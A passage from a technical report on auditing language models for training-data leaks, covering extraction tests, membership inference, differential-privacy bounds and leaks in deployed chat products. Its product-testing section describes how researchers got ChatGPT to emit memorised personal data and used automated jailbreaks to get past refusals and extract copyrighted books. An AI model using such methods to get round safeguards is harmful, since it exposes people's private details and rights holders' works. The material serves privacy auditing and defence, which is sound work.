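| Code, markup and configuration files | 95 | 34 | 35.8% |
| Prose | 405 | 49 | 12.1% |

Before the control, the rate for email addresses was 26.7%, so about a fifth of the raw hits were addresses that the model also produced elsewhere. The overall leak rate rose with model size, from 5.6% at 410 million parameters to 8.4% at 1 billion and 12.8% at 2.8 billion. The share of identifiers that appeared after the wrong prefix stayed around 6% throughout, so the rise was not just due to larger models producing common addresses more often.

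Maricato found no measurable benefit from deduplicating the training data. After the control, the leak rate was 12.8% for the ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter model and 14.0% for the version trained on deduplicated data. Before the control, the rates were 17.2% and 18.0%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). But with 500 documents, the test could have missed a reduction of a few percentage points. The deduplicated model also went through its smaller dataset about one and a half times, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit. However, More and colleagues found lower rates after deduplication. Even so, deleting near-identical documents would do little for Marta Ilves, because the 200 messages that carry her signature are all different.

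Swapping the prefix doesn't catch every false alarm. The model could construct Jonas Reth's email address from his name, but the address would still pass the test because another person's prefix doesn't contain that name. Maricato argues that a model can't reproduce by chance an identifier it never saw. This is reasonable for telephone numbers but less so for addresses built from names, and Maricato did not run the identifier test on unseen addresses. Some of the 64 email leaks may therefore be correct guesses. Thirty-two samples can also miss a common address. If an address appears in one of every 100 unrelated samples, there is a 72% chance that none of the 32 will contain it.

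The method is cheap enough for routine use. At $10 per million output tokens, 32 samples of 64 tokens cost about two cents, and repeating the sampling with the mismatched prefix doubles that.

### What the text alone gives away

Maricato also examined whether a model's samples could show which documents had been in its training data, and compared this method with a classifier that used only the words in each document, not the model. On WikiMIA, a benchmark that contrasts Wikipedia articles about events before and after a training cutoff, the classifier scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score based on how well the model's samples matched the real text reached only 0.52. The classifier could tell the two groups of articles apart because they were about different events.

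The classifier scored 0.65 on MIMIR, a benchmark that compares Pile documents used in training with others that were held back. Adding the best sampling measure raised the score by 0.009, which could be chance.

The results of this test also varied widely between kinds of text. Overall, Pythia-2.8B reproduced at least half of the continuation for 18% of the documents it was trained on and 4% of the held-back ones. Nearly all of the difference came from computer code, where the figures were 67% and 11%. For Wikipedia and ordinary web pages, the results for trained-on and held-back documents were almost the same.

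The clinic's engineers could avoid the problem with dates by holding back some records at random before training. They should hold back all of an employee's letters rather than individual letters, because if they held back only some of Ilves's letters, her signature would still be in the training data.

### When removed text still comes out

It is hard to be sure that a model has never seen a passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch. They gave a model the first 25 tokens of documents and collected the 50-token openings that it completed exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these openings from the training data and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of the openings. When they also deleted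 text that only partly overlapped with the openings, the figure fell to about 1%.

The surviving completions had ordinary causes. Some passages had near-duplicates in the data, some shared shorter runs of words with other documents, and some followed a pattern such as counting. Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could produce the effect deliberately. They fine-tuned models on data constructed to contain no long run of words from a chosen text, and the models still completed that text. A developer could therefore truthfully say that a search for a passage found nothing in the training data, even though the model can reproduce it.

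Cooper and colleagues object to using these results as a reason to distrust extraction. They argue that a model trained on a near-duplicate has seen the content, so completing it is memorisation. They would handle predictable text by comparing it with unseen text of the same kind. The drop from 40% to 1% supports their position. The two papers disagree less than this exchange suggests, because Liu and colleagues mainly criticise using exact overlaps to decide whether a text was in the training data, and they report that completion and membership usually coincide. Auditors therefore need to search for near copies before treating any passage as unseen.

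### From raw hits to attributable leaks

Suppose that the clinic's engineers search the archive for email addresses and find 1,000 different strings. They prompt the model with the text before each one, draw 32 samples and get 130 hits. All the numbers in this example are invented. They check the hits as follows:

1. **Read the strings.** Twenty are names of image files, such as logo@2x.png, which the search pattern mistook for addresses. That leaves 110 hits among 980 real addresses, half with random digits like Ilves's and half made only from a name like Reth's.
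2. **Check the prefix.** In 15 cases, the prefix quotes an earlier message that contains the address. The engineers cut out the quotation and test again, and none of the 15 appears.
3. **Swap the prefix.** Another 15 addresses, mostly shared ones such as reception@tarnfield.example, also appear after an unrelated letter.
4. **Test unseen addresses.** The engineers invent 490 addresses of each type, confirm that none is in the training data, and put them through the same checks.

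| | With random digits | Name only |
|---|---|---|
| Hits on real addresses | 50 | 60 |
| Address not already in the prefix | 42 | 53 |
| Address does not follow an unrelated prefix | 40 | 40 |
| Hits among 490 invented addresses | 1 | 25 |
| Hits beyond what guessing explains | 39 | 15 |

Thirty-two guesses at four digits succeed for roughly one address in 300, so the single hit on an invented address with digits is about what luck would produce. Nearly all of the 40 hits on real addresses with digits are therefore memorised. For name-only addresses, guessing could account for 25 of the 40 hits, and the count alone isn't enough to identify which ones.

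To find out, the engineers calculate the probability of each address after its own prefix. Suppose 12 of the 40 are more probable than all 490 invented addresses. The engineers can list those 12 individually as memorised, because an unseen address of the same type would rank that high at most one time in 491.

The other 28 can still do harm. A stranger who types in Reth's name gets his real address whether the model memorised it or guessed it. But if it was a guess, deleting his letters from the training data won't stop the model from producing it.

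## What membership tests and differential privacy leave untested

An extraction audit of the clinic's model takes thousands of prompts, a set of invented controls and somebody to read the hits. A company might prefer evidence that takes less work to gather. It could report that a membership test, which guesses whether a record was in the training data, did no better than chance, or that it trained the model with differential privacy (DP). Neither is enough by itself to show that a model is safe from extraction, although Liu and colleagues, who devised the rank-based bound b, say that people in the field widely accept either one as a sign of safety. A developer can, however, work out in advance which secrets DP does protect.

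### Why both looked like good substitutes

The simplest membership test calculates the model's loss on a record and classifies the record as training data if the loss is low. Stronger tests account for the fact that some text is easy for any model to predict. One of the strongest, LiRA, trains many reference models on random subsets of a dataset, so that some are trained on the record and others are not, and checks which group the model under test resembles. Testers usually report the AUC, the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training set, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

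A low score on a membership test doesn't prove that a model will never output the record. If a model can output a ten-digit number that it could only have learned in training, it must process that number differently from numbers that weren't in its training data, and a good enough test should detect the difference. Extraction attacks also use membership tests, and the GPT-2 team used them to pick out memorised samples. Cooper and colleagues quote the team's remark that, given a set of samples, extraction "reduces to one of membership inference", but the remark is about sorting text that the model has already output.

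DP has a stronger claim, because it is a mathematical guarantee and doesn't depend on how good the test is. A training procedure M satisfies pure ε-DP if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Under differential privacy, adding one record to the training data can make the model at most e^ε times as likely to output Marta Ilves's address. That is 2.7 times for ε = 1 and 148 times for ε = 5. The limit applies to every attack on the finished model, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

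Researchers have ranked privacy attacks by difficulty. The easiest is telling apart two models whose training data differ in one record. An attacker who can reconstruct that record can also tell the models apart, so a defence against the easier attack should also prevent reconstruction. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) used this idea to derive a limit on how well an attacker can reconstruct a record from a model trained with differential privacy. The same limit seemed likely to cover extraction.

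### Relative and absolute chances

Liu and colleagues argue that extraction does not belong in that ranking. Their argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that an attacker has a probability p₀ of producing a string without access to the model, and p₁ with it. Membership and reconstruction attacks count as successful only to the extent that p₁ exceeds p₀.
2. DP limits this increase. Under pure ε-DP, p₁ is at most e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀), which is close to e^ε · p₀ when p₀ is small.
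3. Extraction depends on p₁ alone. Once the model has output a page of a novel, it makes no difference to the publisher how likely that page was beforehand.
4. If p₀ is already high, p₁ can therefore be high under a strict DP guarantee.
5. If p₀ is tiny, p₁ can be a million times higher and still too low for anyone to extract the string.

The confidentiality notice at the foot of the clinic's emails illustrates the fourth step. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of completing the notice without a particular email in its training data, and 66% with it. An ε of 0.3 allows that increase, and a membership test would barely detect it, but most users who type the opening words will get the notice. A random string whose probability rises from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁹ illustrates the fifth step. ε would have to be nearly 14 to allow that increase, and a membership test could detect it easily, but an attacker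 would still need about 700 million attempts for a 50% chance of getting the string.

Liu and colleagues turn these steps into two theorems. The first is that resistance to distinguishing attacks does not imply resistance to extraction. They compare the greatest advantage that DP allows an attacker in telling two models apart, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), with the greatest extraction probability it allows. The extraction limit is larger whenever p₀ is above (e^ε − 1)/(3e^ε − 1), which is true for every ε if p₀ is above one third. With ε = 1 and p₀ = 0.3, for example, the limits are 46% for distinguishing and 54% for extraction. The second theorem, which applies when p₀ is small, is that resistance to extraction does not imply resistance to distinguishing attacks.

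Both proofs compare upper limits, but they don't show that any model reaches those limits. For the first theorem, a simple example does. A program that ignores its training data and prints the same copyrighted poem every time satisfies DP with ε = 0, and no membership test can beat chance against it.

A defender of DP could reply that the program leaked nothing, since it would have printed the poem anyway. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that a model can produce a string for reasons unrelated to the private copy. This is a good answer for Jonas Reth, whose address anyone can guess from his name, but it doesn't help the poet, or Ilves, whose address appears in 200 messages. If the company treats each message as a separate record, DP compares a model trained on 200 copies with one trained on 199, and both may output the address.

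### What experiments have found

Liu and colleagues looked for both situations in real text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails and used the original GPT-2 to estimate how likely each short fragment was before fine-tuning. Some fragments were easy to extract although fine-tuning had hardly changed their probability. Others had become far more probable but were still hard to extract.

A larger experiment shows that a membership test can identify training documents that are impractical to extract. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to run LiRA properly. One test attacked a 140-million-parameter model trained for a single pass over about 7 million documents. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. None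 of the 713 was extractable in practice. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Such a small model, trained in a single pass, would probably leak little anyway, so the result can't show whether the two risks go together in a model that leaks more. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, come closer to answering that. They planted email addresses and telephone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four models, then tested whether membership scores could predict which ones the models would output. A recent membership test that compares short windows of text predicted this with an AUC of 0.544 across all the models trained without DP noise, although in separate runs it had recognised training records with an AUC above 0.96 for several models. Plain loss predicted extraction better, at 0.691,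 but an auditor who used it to choose which addresses to protect would still miss many.

Earlier studies had found that membership scores correlate with extraction, and Liu and colleagues explain the disagreement convincingly. A raw loss score reflects how probable the text is under the model, which also determines extraction. A calibrated score adjusts for how hard the text is to predict, for example by subtracting a reference model's loss, so it measures the change due to training. In their experiments, the test that used a reference model was best at recognising training data but had the weakest correlation with extraction. Improving a membership test can therefore make it worse at predicting what will leak.

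A low score may also mean that the test was weak. In Hayes and colleagues' main experiments, LiRA needed 128 reference models for each attack, and few companies could afford to train that many large models. Cheaper tests often do little better than chance, and even LiRA stayed below an AUC of 0.7 under typical training conditions. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) shows that someone can deliberately build a model that passes loss-based audits while still leaking a secret.

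### When differential privacy is enough

Che and colleagues also work out when a DP guarantee does protect a secret. They measure how unpredictable the secret is in bits. If its most likely value has probability q, its unpredictability H is −log₂ q, so a secret with 1,024 equally likely values has 10 bits. Without the model, an attacker with m guesses has at most an m/2ᴴ chance of including the right answer. Pure ε-DP multiplies that chance by at most e^ε. To keep the result below a chosen risk τ, the secret needs

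H ≥ ε · log₂ e + log₂(m/τ).

The condition is sufficient for any kind of secret. If all possible values are equally likely and τ is at most one half, the condition is also exact: for any secret below the threshold, some procedure satisfies ε-DP and still exceeds the risk. That procedure may be very different from ordinary training, so a real model may not leak a secret that falls below the threshold.

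Suppose ε is 5, the attacker has one guess and the company accepts a 1% risk. The first term is 5 × 1.443 = 7.2 bits and the second is log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, so the secret needs about 13.9 bits. A random ten-digit number has 33.2 bits, well above the requirement, while a random four-digit PIN falls just short with 13.3. For the PIN, DP still limits the attacker's chance to about 1.5%, compared with 0.01% for a blind guess. The same limit would apply to the four digits in Ilves's address if the address had appeared in only one record.

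The threshold also depends on m, the number of guesses allowed. Allowing 1,000 guesses raises it by 10 bits, to 23.8. Only the attacker's final answers count toward m, and prompts are unlimited. A cash machine keeps m small by blocking a card after three wrong PINs. Nothing similar stops a stranger from sending the same email to all 10,000 possible versions of Ilves's address, so DP gives no useful guarantee for four digits in that case.

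Unpredictability also depends on what the attacker already knows. A North American telephone number has ten digits, but someone who knows the area code and exchange has only four left to guess. Popular values make guessing easier too. If one person in ten chose 1234 as a PIN, a PIN would have only 3.3 bits of unpredictability, and the formula would guarantee no useful protection at ε = 5, even for people who had picked theirs at random. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) criticises earlier reconstruction limits because the chance of guessing the most common value may be very different from a real attacker's chance of success. It calculates the baseline for a specific attack instead.

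Che and colleagues' result is compatible with the first of Liu and colleagues' theorems. If a secret is extracted at a rate above τ despite DP, it must have been too easy to guess beforehand. Che and colleagues show this with a simple program that released noisy counts with ε = 1. With four guesses, an attacker recovered a predictable 2.5-bit secret 41% of the time, but blind guessing would have succeeded about 36% of the time. With the same program, the success rate for a random 10-bit secret was about 1%.

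### Repeated records

The guarantee weakens quickly when a secret appears in more than one record. DP limits the effect of one record to a factor of e^ε, so k records can have an effect of up to e^(kε), and kε replaces ε in the formula. At ε = 5, each extra copy raises the threshold by 7.2 bits. With Ilves's 200 messages, the threshold would be about 1,449 bits, so her address would need 437 random digits to be covered.

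The usual way to train with DP, called DP-SGD, gives a slightly weaker guarantee. It limits how far each example can move the weights and adds random noise, and the resulting inequality has an extra term:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The limit on extraction also rises by δ, so this kind of DP cannot guarantee a risk below δ for any secret, however long. With a single copy and a typical δ of 0.00001, the difference hardly matters. But repetition increases δ as well. The standard conversion for k copies replaces it with

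δ_k = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

For a random ten-digit number, one guess and ε = 5, the two kinds of DP limit the chance of extraction as follows:

| Copies in the training data | Pure DP | DP with δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000015% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 22% |
| 4 | 4.9% | No limit |
| 5 | No useful limit | No limit |

With three copies, nearly all of the 22% comes from δ, so a longer number would barely lower the limit. The conversion is conservative, and a developer who tracks the noise more precisely may be able to prove a lower limit. Real models can also leak much less than the guarantee allows. Noor and colleagues used the same ε and δ and observed no extraction even with 50 copies. But their result covers only the models and attacks they tested, and a company that relies on it is relying on an extraction test rather than on DP.

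Before quoting an ε, the clinic's software company should therefore check what counts as one record. If it trains the model with all of Ilves's messages as one record, the first row of the table applies to a secret that appears only in her messages. If each message is a separate record, the guarantee gives her address no meaningful protection.

### What membership tests are good for

Membership tests are a good way to check whether a DP guarantee is true. If a model satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, the share of training records that a test recognises can be at most e^ε times the share of unseen records it wrongly flags, plus δ. Suppose the engineers plant canaries, and a test recognises 30% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of similar strings that they left out. The ratio is 30, so ε must be at least about ln 30 = 3.4, less an allowance for sampling error. If the company had claimed an ε of 2, its training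 code or its calculations would contain a mistake.

Panda and colleagues used their stronger canaries in this way on a language model trained with a theoretical ε of 4 and found that the true value was at least about 1. The test took a single training run and didn't require reference models or observing the training. The gap between 1 and 4 may mean that the theory overestimates the leakage or that a better test would find more, and this kind of audit can't show which. A low result is therefore only weak evidence that a model is private, though a result above the claimed ε is strong evidence of an error.

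Extracting canaries can also expose a false DP claim, but only if the canaries are hard enough to guess. When Che and colleagues planted canaries in a language model trained with ε = 4, they guessed 32% of those below their threshold of 9.1 bits without using the trained model, and none of the 39 above it. An auditor who extracted one of the easy canaries would therefore have learned very little. Membership tests, by contrast, scored close to 1 on both easy and hard canaries when the canaries had left a trace.

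Outsiders also use membership tests to decide which of a model's outputs are likely to be real training data. Al Sahili and colleagues compared how well several tests do this.

Finally, membership itself can be private. If the archive came from an addiction clinic, a stranger who confirmed that it contained a letter about a particular patient would learn that the patient had been treated there, even if the model never output any of the letter. An extraction audit would not detect that risk.

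## Testing the finished product

Most of the extraction tests described so far used a base model, which has had only its first round of training and continues whatever text it receives. The clinic's staff will instead use a letter-writing service built on top of that model. Someone who types in Marta Ilves's signature there may get back only a question about what sort of letter they need, though the address may still be in the weights. Between pre-training and release, developers make several changes that affect what users see, but most of these leave the memorised data in the weights.

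### From base model to product

Assistant training makes the biggest difference. The developer trains the model further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its replies. A base model given the signature continues from the last character, but a chat model cannot, because the software adds a marker after the user's message to start the assistant's turn, and the model writes what normally follows such a marker. Nasr and colleagues give this format as one reason the usual extraction tests fail on chat models. Developers also train assistants to refuse certain requests, often including those for someone's private details.

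The rest of the product is software around the model, which doesn't change the weights. A filter may block replies that match protected text. The developer may fix the sampling settings so that users can't choose greedy decoding, and may cap the length of replies or the number of prompts per day.

A model can also memorise data during assistant training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) generated many samples from finished models and compared each with the closest example from this later training. Many samples were exact or near-exact copies. The paper's measure of closeness reflects meaning as well as wording, so it is more lenient than a 50-token exact match, and the test was possible only for models whose developers publish these examples. Still, if the company used real letters from Tarnfield Clinic as examples of good replies, an audit of the base model would miss anything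 the model memorised at that stage.

### What outsiders can measure

A tester with a public account can send prompts, read the replies and count how often a given text appears. This is enough to prove a leak if the text is long and distinctive, but it can rarely rule one out.

*Extracting books from production language models*, by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, describes the limits of testing through a public interface. Outsiders usually can't see the probability of each token, so they can't calculate the chance that the model will generate a particular suffix. They have to estimate it by repeating the prompt, which can take hundreds of attempts. They also have little control over how the model picks tokens, so they can't use beam search to find near copies. The company can change the product at any time, so Ahmed and colleagues kept their experiments within about a month. Even then, GPT-4.1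 sometimes refused a request and later accepted an identical one.

Outsiders can't search the training data, so Nasr and colleagues used 9 terabytes of public web text as a substitute. They counted output as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens of it appeared there. When they checked 494 outputs by hand with a search engine, they found 150 on the web but only 70 in their own collection, so their automatic count had missed about half.

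A refusal is the hardest result to interpret, because it looks the same whether or not the model has memorised the address.

### What assistant training hides

Nasr and colleagues' attack on ChatGPT in 2023 remains the clearest demonstration. With ordinary prompts, ChatGPT looked safer than any other model they tested. Of 50 million tokens it generated, 0.02% belonged to a 50-token run that also appeared in their web collection, compared with 0.031% for a small OPT model that had memorised very little. They then found a way to make ChatGPT drop its chat style and produce raw text like that on the web. For $200 they obtained more than 10,000 different training passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they checked, 16.9% contained personal information that the model had memorised.

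Nasr and colleagues also tested the effect of the chat format directly. They took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced under attack and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, although it had already produced all of them. A related OpenAI model, which had some assistant training but was not conversational, completed 75%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that red-teaming a model like ChatGPT for privacy will be difficult without access to the base model as well.

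This is strong evidence that assistant training hides memorised text. It is weaker evidence about how much the training removes, because the sample included only passages that ChatGPT could still produce, which excluded any that the training had erased. The 75% figure does suggest that the two models had kept much of the same material from pre-training.

The attack no longer works, and it did not work on the other commercial models that Nasr and colleagues tried. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four newer products with 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the team used an automated jailbreak,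 a program that keeps varying a request until the model complies.

For the first Harry Potter book, the best runs went as follows:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Requests to continue | Cost of continuing | Share of book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |

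The last column counts only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. But most combinations of model and book gave 10% or less, and the team had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none could continue its opening.

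The table can't be used to rank the models because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one, partly to avoid its filters, and report single runs. GPT-4.1's 4.0% mostly reflects its refusing to continue past the end of the first chapter. The team recovered more text from it when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. A model with a low score can also copy in ways the score doesn't measure. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but it retold scenes from the book in new words with the same characters, which may matter in copyright law.

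The results show that a patient user with a small budget could get past the refusals and filters on widely used products. They apply to four models from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

### How often models leak when nobody attacks

Most users aren't trying to extract anything. To find out what they might receive by accident, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared ordinary prompts with extraction attempts on the same models. Their test, called PropMe, requires the complete training data, so they used three open base models:

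- Comma, with 7 billion parameters, learned from Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text.
- DFM Decoder is Comma after further training on a mixture of two-thirds Danish text and one-third Common Pile.
- OLMo 3, with 32 billion parameters, learned from Dolma 3, a collection of about 6 trillion tokens, mostly from the web.

The researchers tested DFM Decoder against both the Danish and the English collections, which brought the total to four pairs of model and data. For each pair, they generated 10,000 outputs with each of five kinds of prompt: no text, one common word, an everyday sentence, a sentence from an unfamiliar source that resembled the training data, and the first 50 tokens of a training document. They removed any sentence of the third or fourth kind that appeared in the training data.

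They then traced all 200,000 outputs through the training data:

1. They indexed the data by sorting every position in it according to the text that follows, so that a program can look up any string without reading the whole collection.
2. For each position in an output, the program found the longest run of tokens starting there that occurs word for word in the data.
3. It kept the runs made up of the rarest tokens, about one for every 20 tokens of output, to avoid matching common phrases.
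4. It retrieved up to ten training documents for each run, and joined overlapping runs if the combined text also occurred in the data.

In a check with 360 excerpts from known documents, the program found the right document for 357. Each of the other three excerpts occurred in more than ten documents, and every document the program retrieved for them contained the excerpt. Building the index for Dolma 3 took at least 60,000 processor-hours and 52 terabytes of storage, but searching it for 64 texts took 7.4 seconds. A developer with such an index could trace a large sample of its product's replies.

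The next table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training data:

| Model and data | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Similar sentence | Training prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Danish text | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
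| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

Everyday sentences led to far less copying than prefixes from the training data did. The chance of copying grows with repeated sampling, though, and between 3.3% and 7.2% of the everyday sentences produced a long copy in at least one of ten outputs.

In three of the four pairs, the models copied at least as much without a prompt as they did after a training prefix. The difference is clear for OLMo 3 and, on this measure, for Comma, but it could be chance for DFM Decoder's Danish text. The exception is DFM Decoder's English text, because the model mostly writes Danish when it has no prompt and so has little opportunity to copy English.

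Barmina and colleagues express the comparison as a propensity score,

PM = p / (p + c),

where p is the rate for an ordinary setting and c is the rate for training prefixes. A score of 0.5 means that the two are equal. OLMo 3 scores 0.82 with no prompt and 0.16 after a similar sentence. The score says nothing about the amount of copying, since rates of 1% and 1% give the same 0.5 as rates of 40% and 40%, so Barmina and colleagues report the rates alongside it.

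Most of what the models copied without a prompt was harmless. Barmina and colleagues examined 100 matching outputs for each model and setting. About half of Comma's were software licences and code, and 72 of OLMo 3's were code or coding exercises. The Danish matches were mainly notices of sales and auctions from old newspapers. But some of the copied text was rare. When they counted only passages whose first 50 tokens occur once in the training data, Comma's rate was 6.6% without a prompt and 5.1% after a training prefix.

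The tracing also exposed a weakness in ordinary extraction tests. After a training prefix, the models produced the true next 50 tokens only 1.0% to 2.2% of the time, but 9.0% to 13.6% of the outputs contained a long copied passage. Most of the copied text came from other documents. If the clinic's engineers prompt the model with Ilves's letters and look only for Ilves's address, they may overlook a colleague's address in the same output. They should search every output for every identifier in the archive.

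It is unclear how far the results apply to products. Barmina and colleagues did not test any assistants, and their prompts were not a sample of real requests. A chat product never runs without a prompt, because even an empty conversation contains the marker for the assistant's turn. The 41.4% figure therefore matters mainly to people who download a base model. It may also help explain the attack on ChatGPT, since Nasr and colleagues suspect their method made the model behave as if it were starting a new document.

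The closest figures for assistants come from Aerni and colleagues, who gave chat models ordinary requests and found that up to 15% of the output overlapped with text on the web. Their rates aren't comparable with those in the table because they counted matches of only 50 characters, or eight or nine words. Neither study measured how often a model reveals short identifiers such as email addresses. A 50-token rule would miss an address of eight tokens.

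### Finding the source of a leak

Tracing can show that a text was in the training data, but not that the product took it from there. Suppose that a receptionist finds Ilves's address in a draft from the letter-writing service. The model may have memorised it. The service may also have found it through a web search, in a file that the receptionist had connected, or in notes that it keeps about earlier conversations. The engineers could look for the source like this:

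1. They save everything the model received, including search results, extracts from files and stored notes. If the address is there, the model probably copied it.
2. They repeat the request from a new account with search off, no connected files and an empty memory.
3. If the address still appears, they check that it isn't a guess, using invented addresses of the same type.
4. If it doesn't appear, they calculate its probability from the weights, since a few failed attempts prove little.
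5. They switch the other sources back on one at a time.

Engineers need to check the saved record as well as switch sources off. A web page might give Ilves's job title and department but not her address, and so act as a longer prefix that brings out the memorised address. The leak would then stop when the engineers turned off the search, even though the address came from the weights.

Canaries can make it clearer where the product got a piece of information. The engineers could invent an employee and give her a different random address in each of four places: the training data, a web page, a connected file and the stored notes. If the product outputs one of these addresses, the engineers can tell which source it came from.

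Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, used this idea to study stored memory. They hid three random codes in each of 500 chat histories, saved the histories in an assistant's memory, and questioned the assistant to try to recover the codes. There were more than 5 billion possible codes, and the models had not been trained on the ones used, so any code they recovered must have come from the memory. When the memory held the original messages, they recovered 73% of the codes with Gemma 3 12B and 70% with GPT-4o-mini, averaged over several settings. When it held only summaries of the key facts, they recovered 29% and 28%.

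When Chen and colleagues deleted the original message but not its summary, they could still recover the code in about 20% of cases. Once they also deleted, rewrote or redacted the summary, they recovered none. An engineer who deleted only the message and then saw the address again might wrongly conclude that it was stored in the model's weights. The deletion tests used just 50 histories. They also checked only for exact codes, so they would not detect a personal fact that the assistant remembered in different words.

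### The telephone-number reports

In May 2026, several news outlets reported that chatbots were giving out people's real telephone numbers. The original report was Eileen Guo's 13 May article in *MIT Technology Review*. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, in *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), confirmed that Guo had covered research by its doctoral student Yael Eiger and two collaborators on using chatbots to find personal information. The journalist Matt Novak, in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), described one of Guo's cases, in which a software developer in Israel began receiving customer-service calls after Gemini gave out his number.

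The calls show that the harm was real, but not where Gemini got the number. Gemini could have memorised it, found it on a web page that listed it by mistake, or made up a number that happened to be his. Novak notes that people assume such numbers come from training data. To test that assumption, someone would have to repeat the requests with search off, and Google would have to check its training data and its records of the conversations.

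Novak's own experience is easier to analyse. He asked five chatbots for his telephone number, and ChatGPT gave one that he had used for many years, along with a former address. A full telephone number matched to the right name can't be a lucky guess. Both details appeared in an obscure PDF of a records request that he had made to a US government agency in 2016, and Novak thinks ChatGPT took them from there. That makes a web search the more likely explanation, although a public document from 2016 could also have been in the training data.

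Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give Novak's number, which shows only how those products responded to his requests. Gemini named him when he typed in a number he gives out publicly and asked whose it was. Perplexity withheld his number but gave his username on the messaging service Signal. A product test should therefore ask for each type of identifier separately and try both directions, from name to number and from number to name.

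Such cases have continued. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reported that a Spanish engineer had received at least eight calls or messages in three months that were meant for pharmacies and other businesses. Gemini and ChatGPT had both given out the engineer's number instead. They are unlikely to have invented the same number independently. A shared source is more plausible, but it could be either a web page that both products found or a document that both models had trained on.

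## Auditing models fine-tuned on sensitive records

A hospital or bank that fine-tunes a model on its own records faces a greater risk of training-data extraction. The dataset is small, so training usually goes over it several times. The same person also turns up in many records, because patients come back and customers keep their accounts. The most likely attackers know more than a stranger would. A former husband or an insurer may know a patient's date of birth and the day of their last appointment, which is enough to write a good prefix. Restricting the model to staff doesn't remove the risk, since some employees who can use the model may not be entitled to open every file.

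### How many copies it takes

Noor and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on repetition in fine-tuning. They took 800 email addresses and telephone numbers from a dataset of texts with personal details, and planted each one 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times among 75,000 ordinary training examples. Each planted example used the text leading up to the secret as a prompt and trained the model to supply the rest. They fine-tuned four models of roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters, three times each. Every run made three passes over the data, so a secret with 50 copies went through training 150 times.

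They then gave each model the leading text and counted a leak if the greedy output contained the secret:

| Copies | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

Each row uses different secrets, so Noor and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B on a single set of 50 secrets, varying the number of copies. The leak rate rose from zero with one copy to 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with fifty, which confirms that repetition was the cause.

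The number of copies of a secret that a model can be trained on without leaking it depends on the training settings, so the table does not establish a safety limit of, say, ten copies for Gemma 3 1B. In another set of runs, Noor and colleagues chose the settings separately for each model to get the best results on its ordinary tasks. With those settings, Gemma 3 1B leaked about 30% of the secrets that had a single copy, though this varied a lot between runs, and 94% of those with ten. VaultGemma leaked 96% of those with ten. A developer who changes the settings has to measure again.

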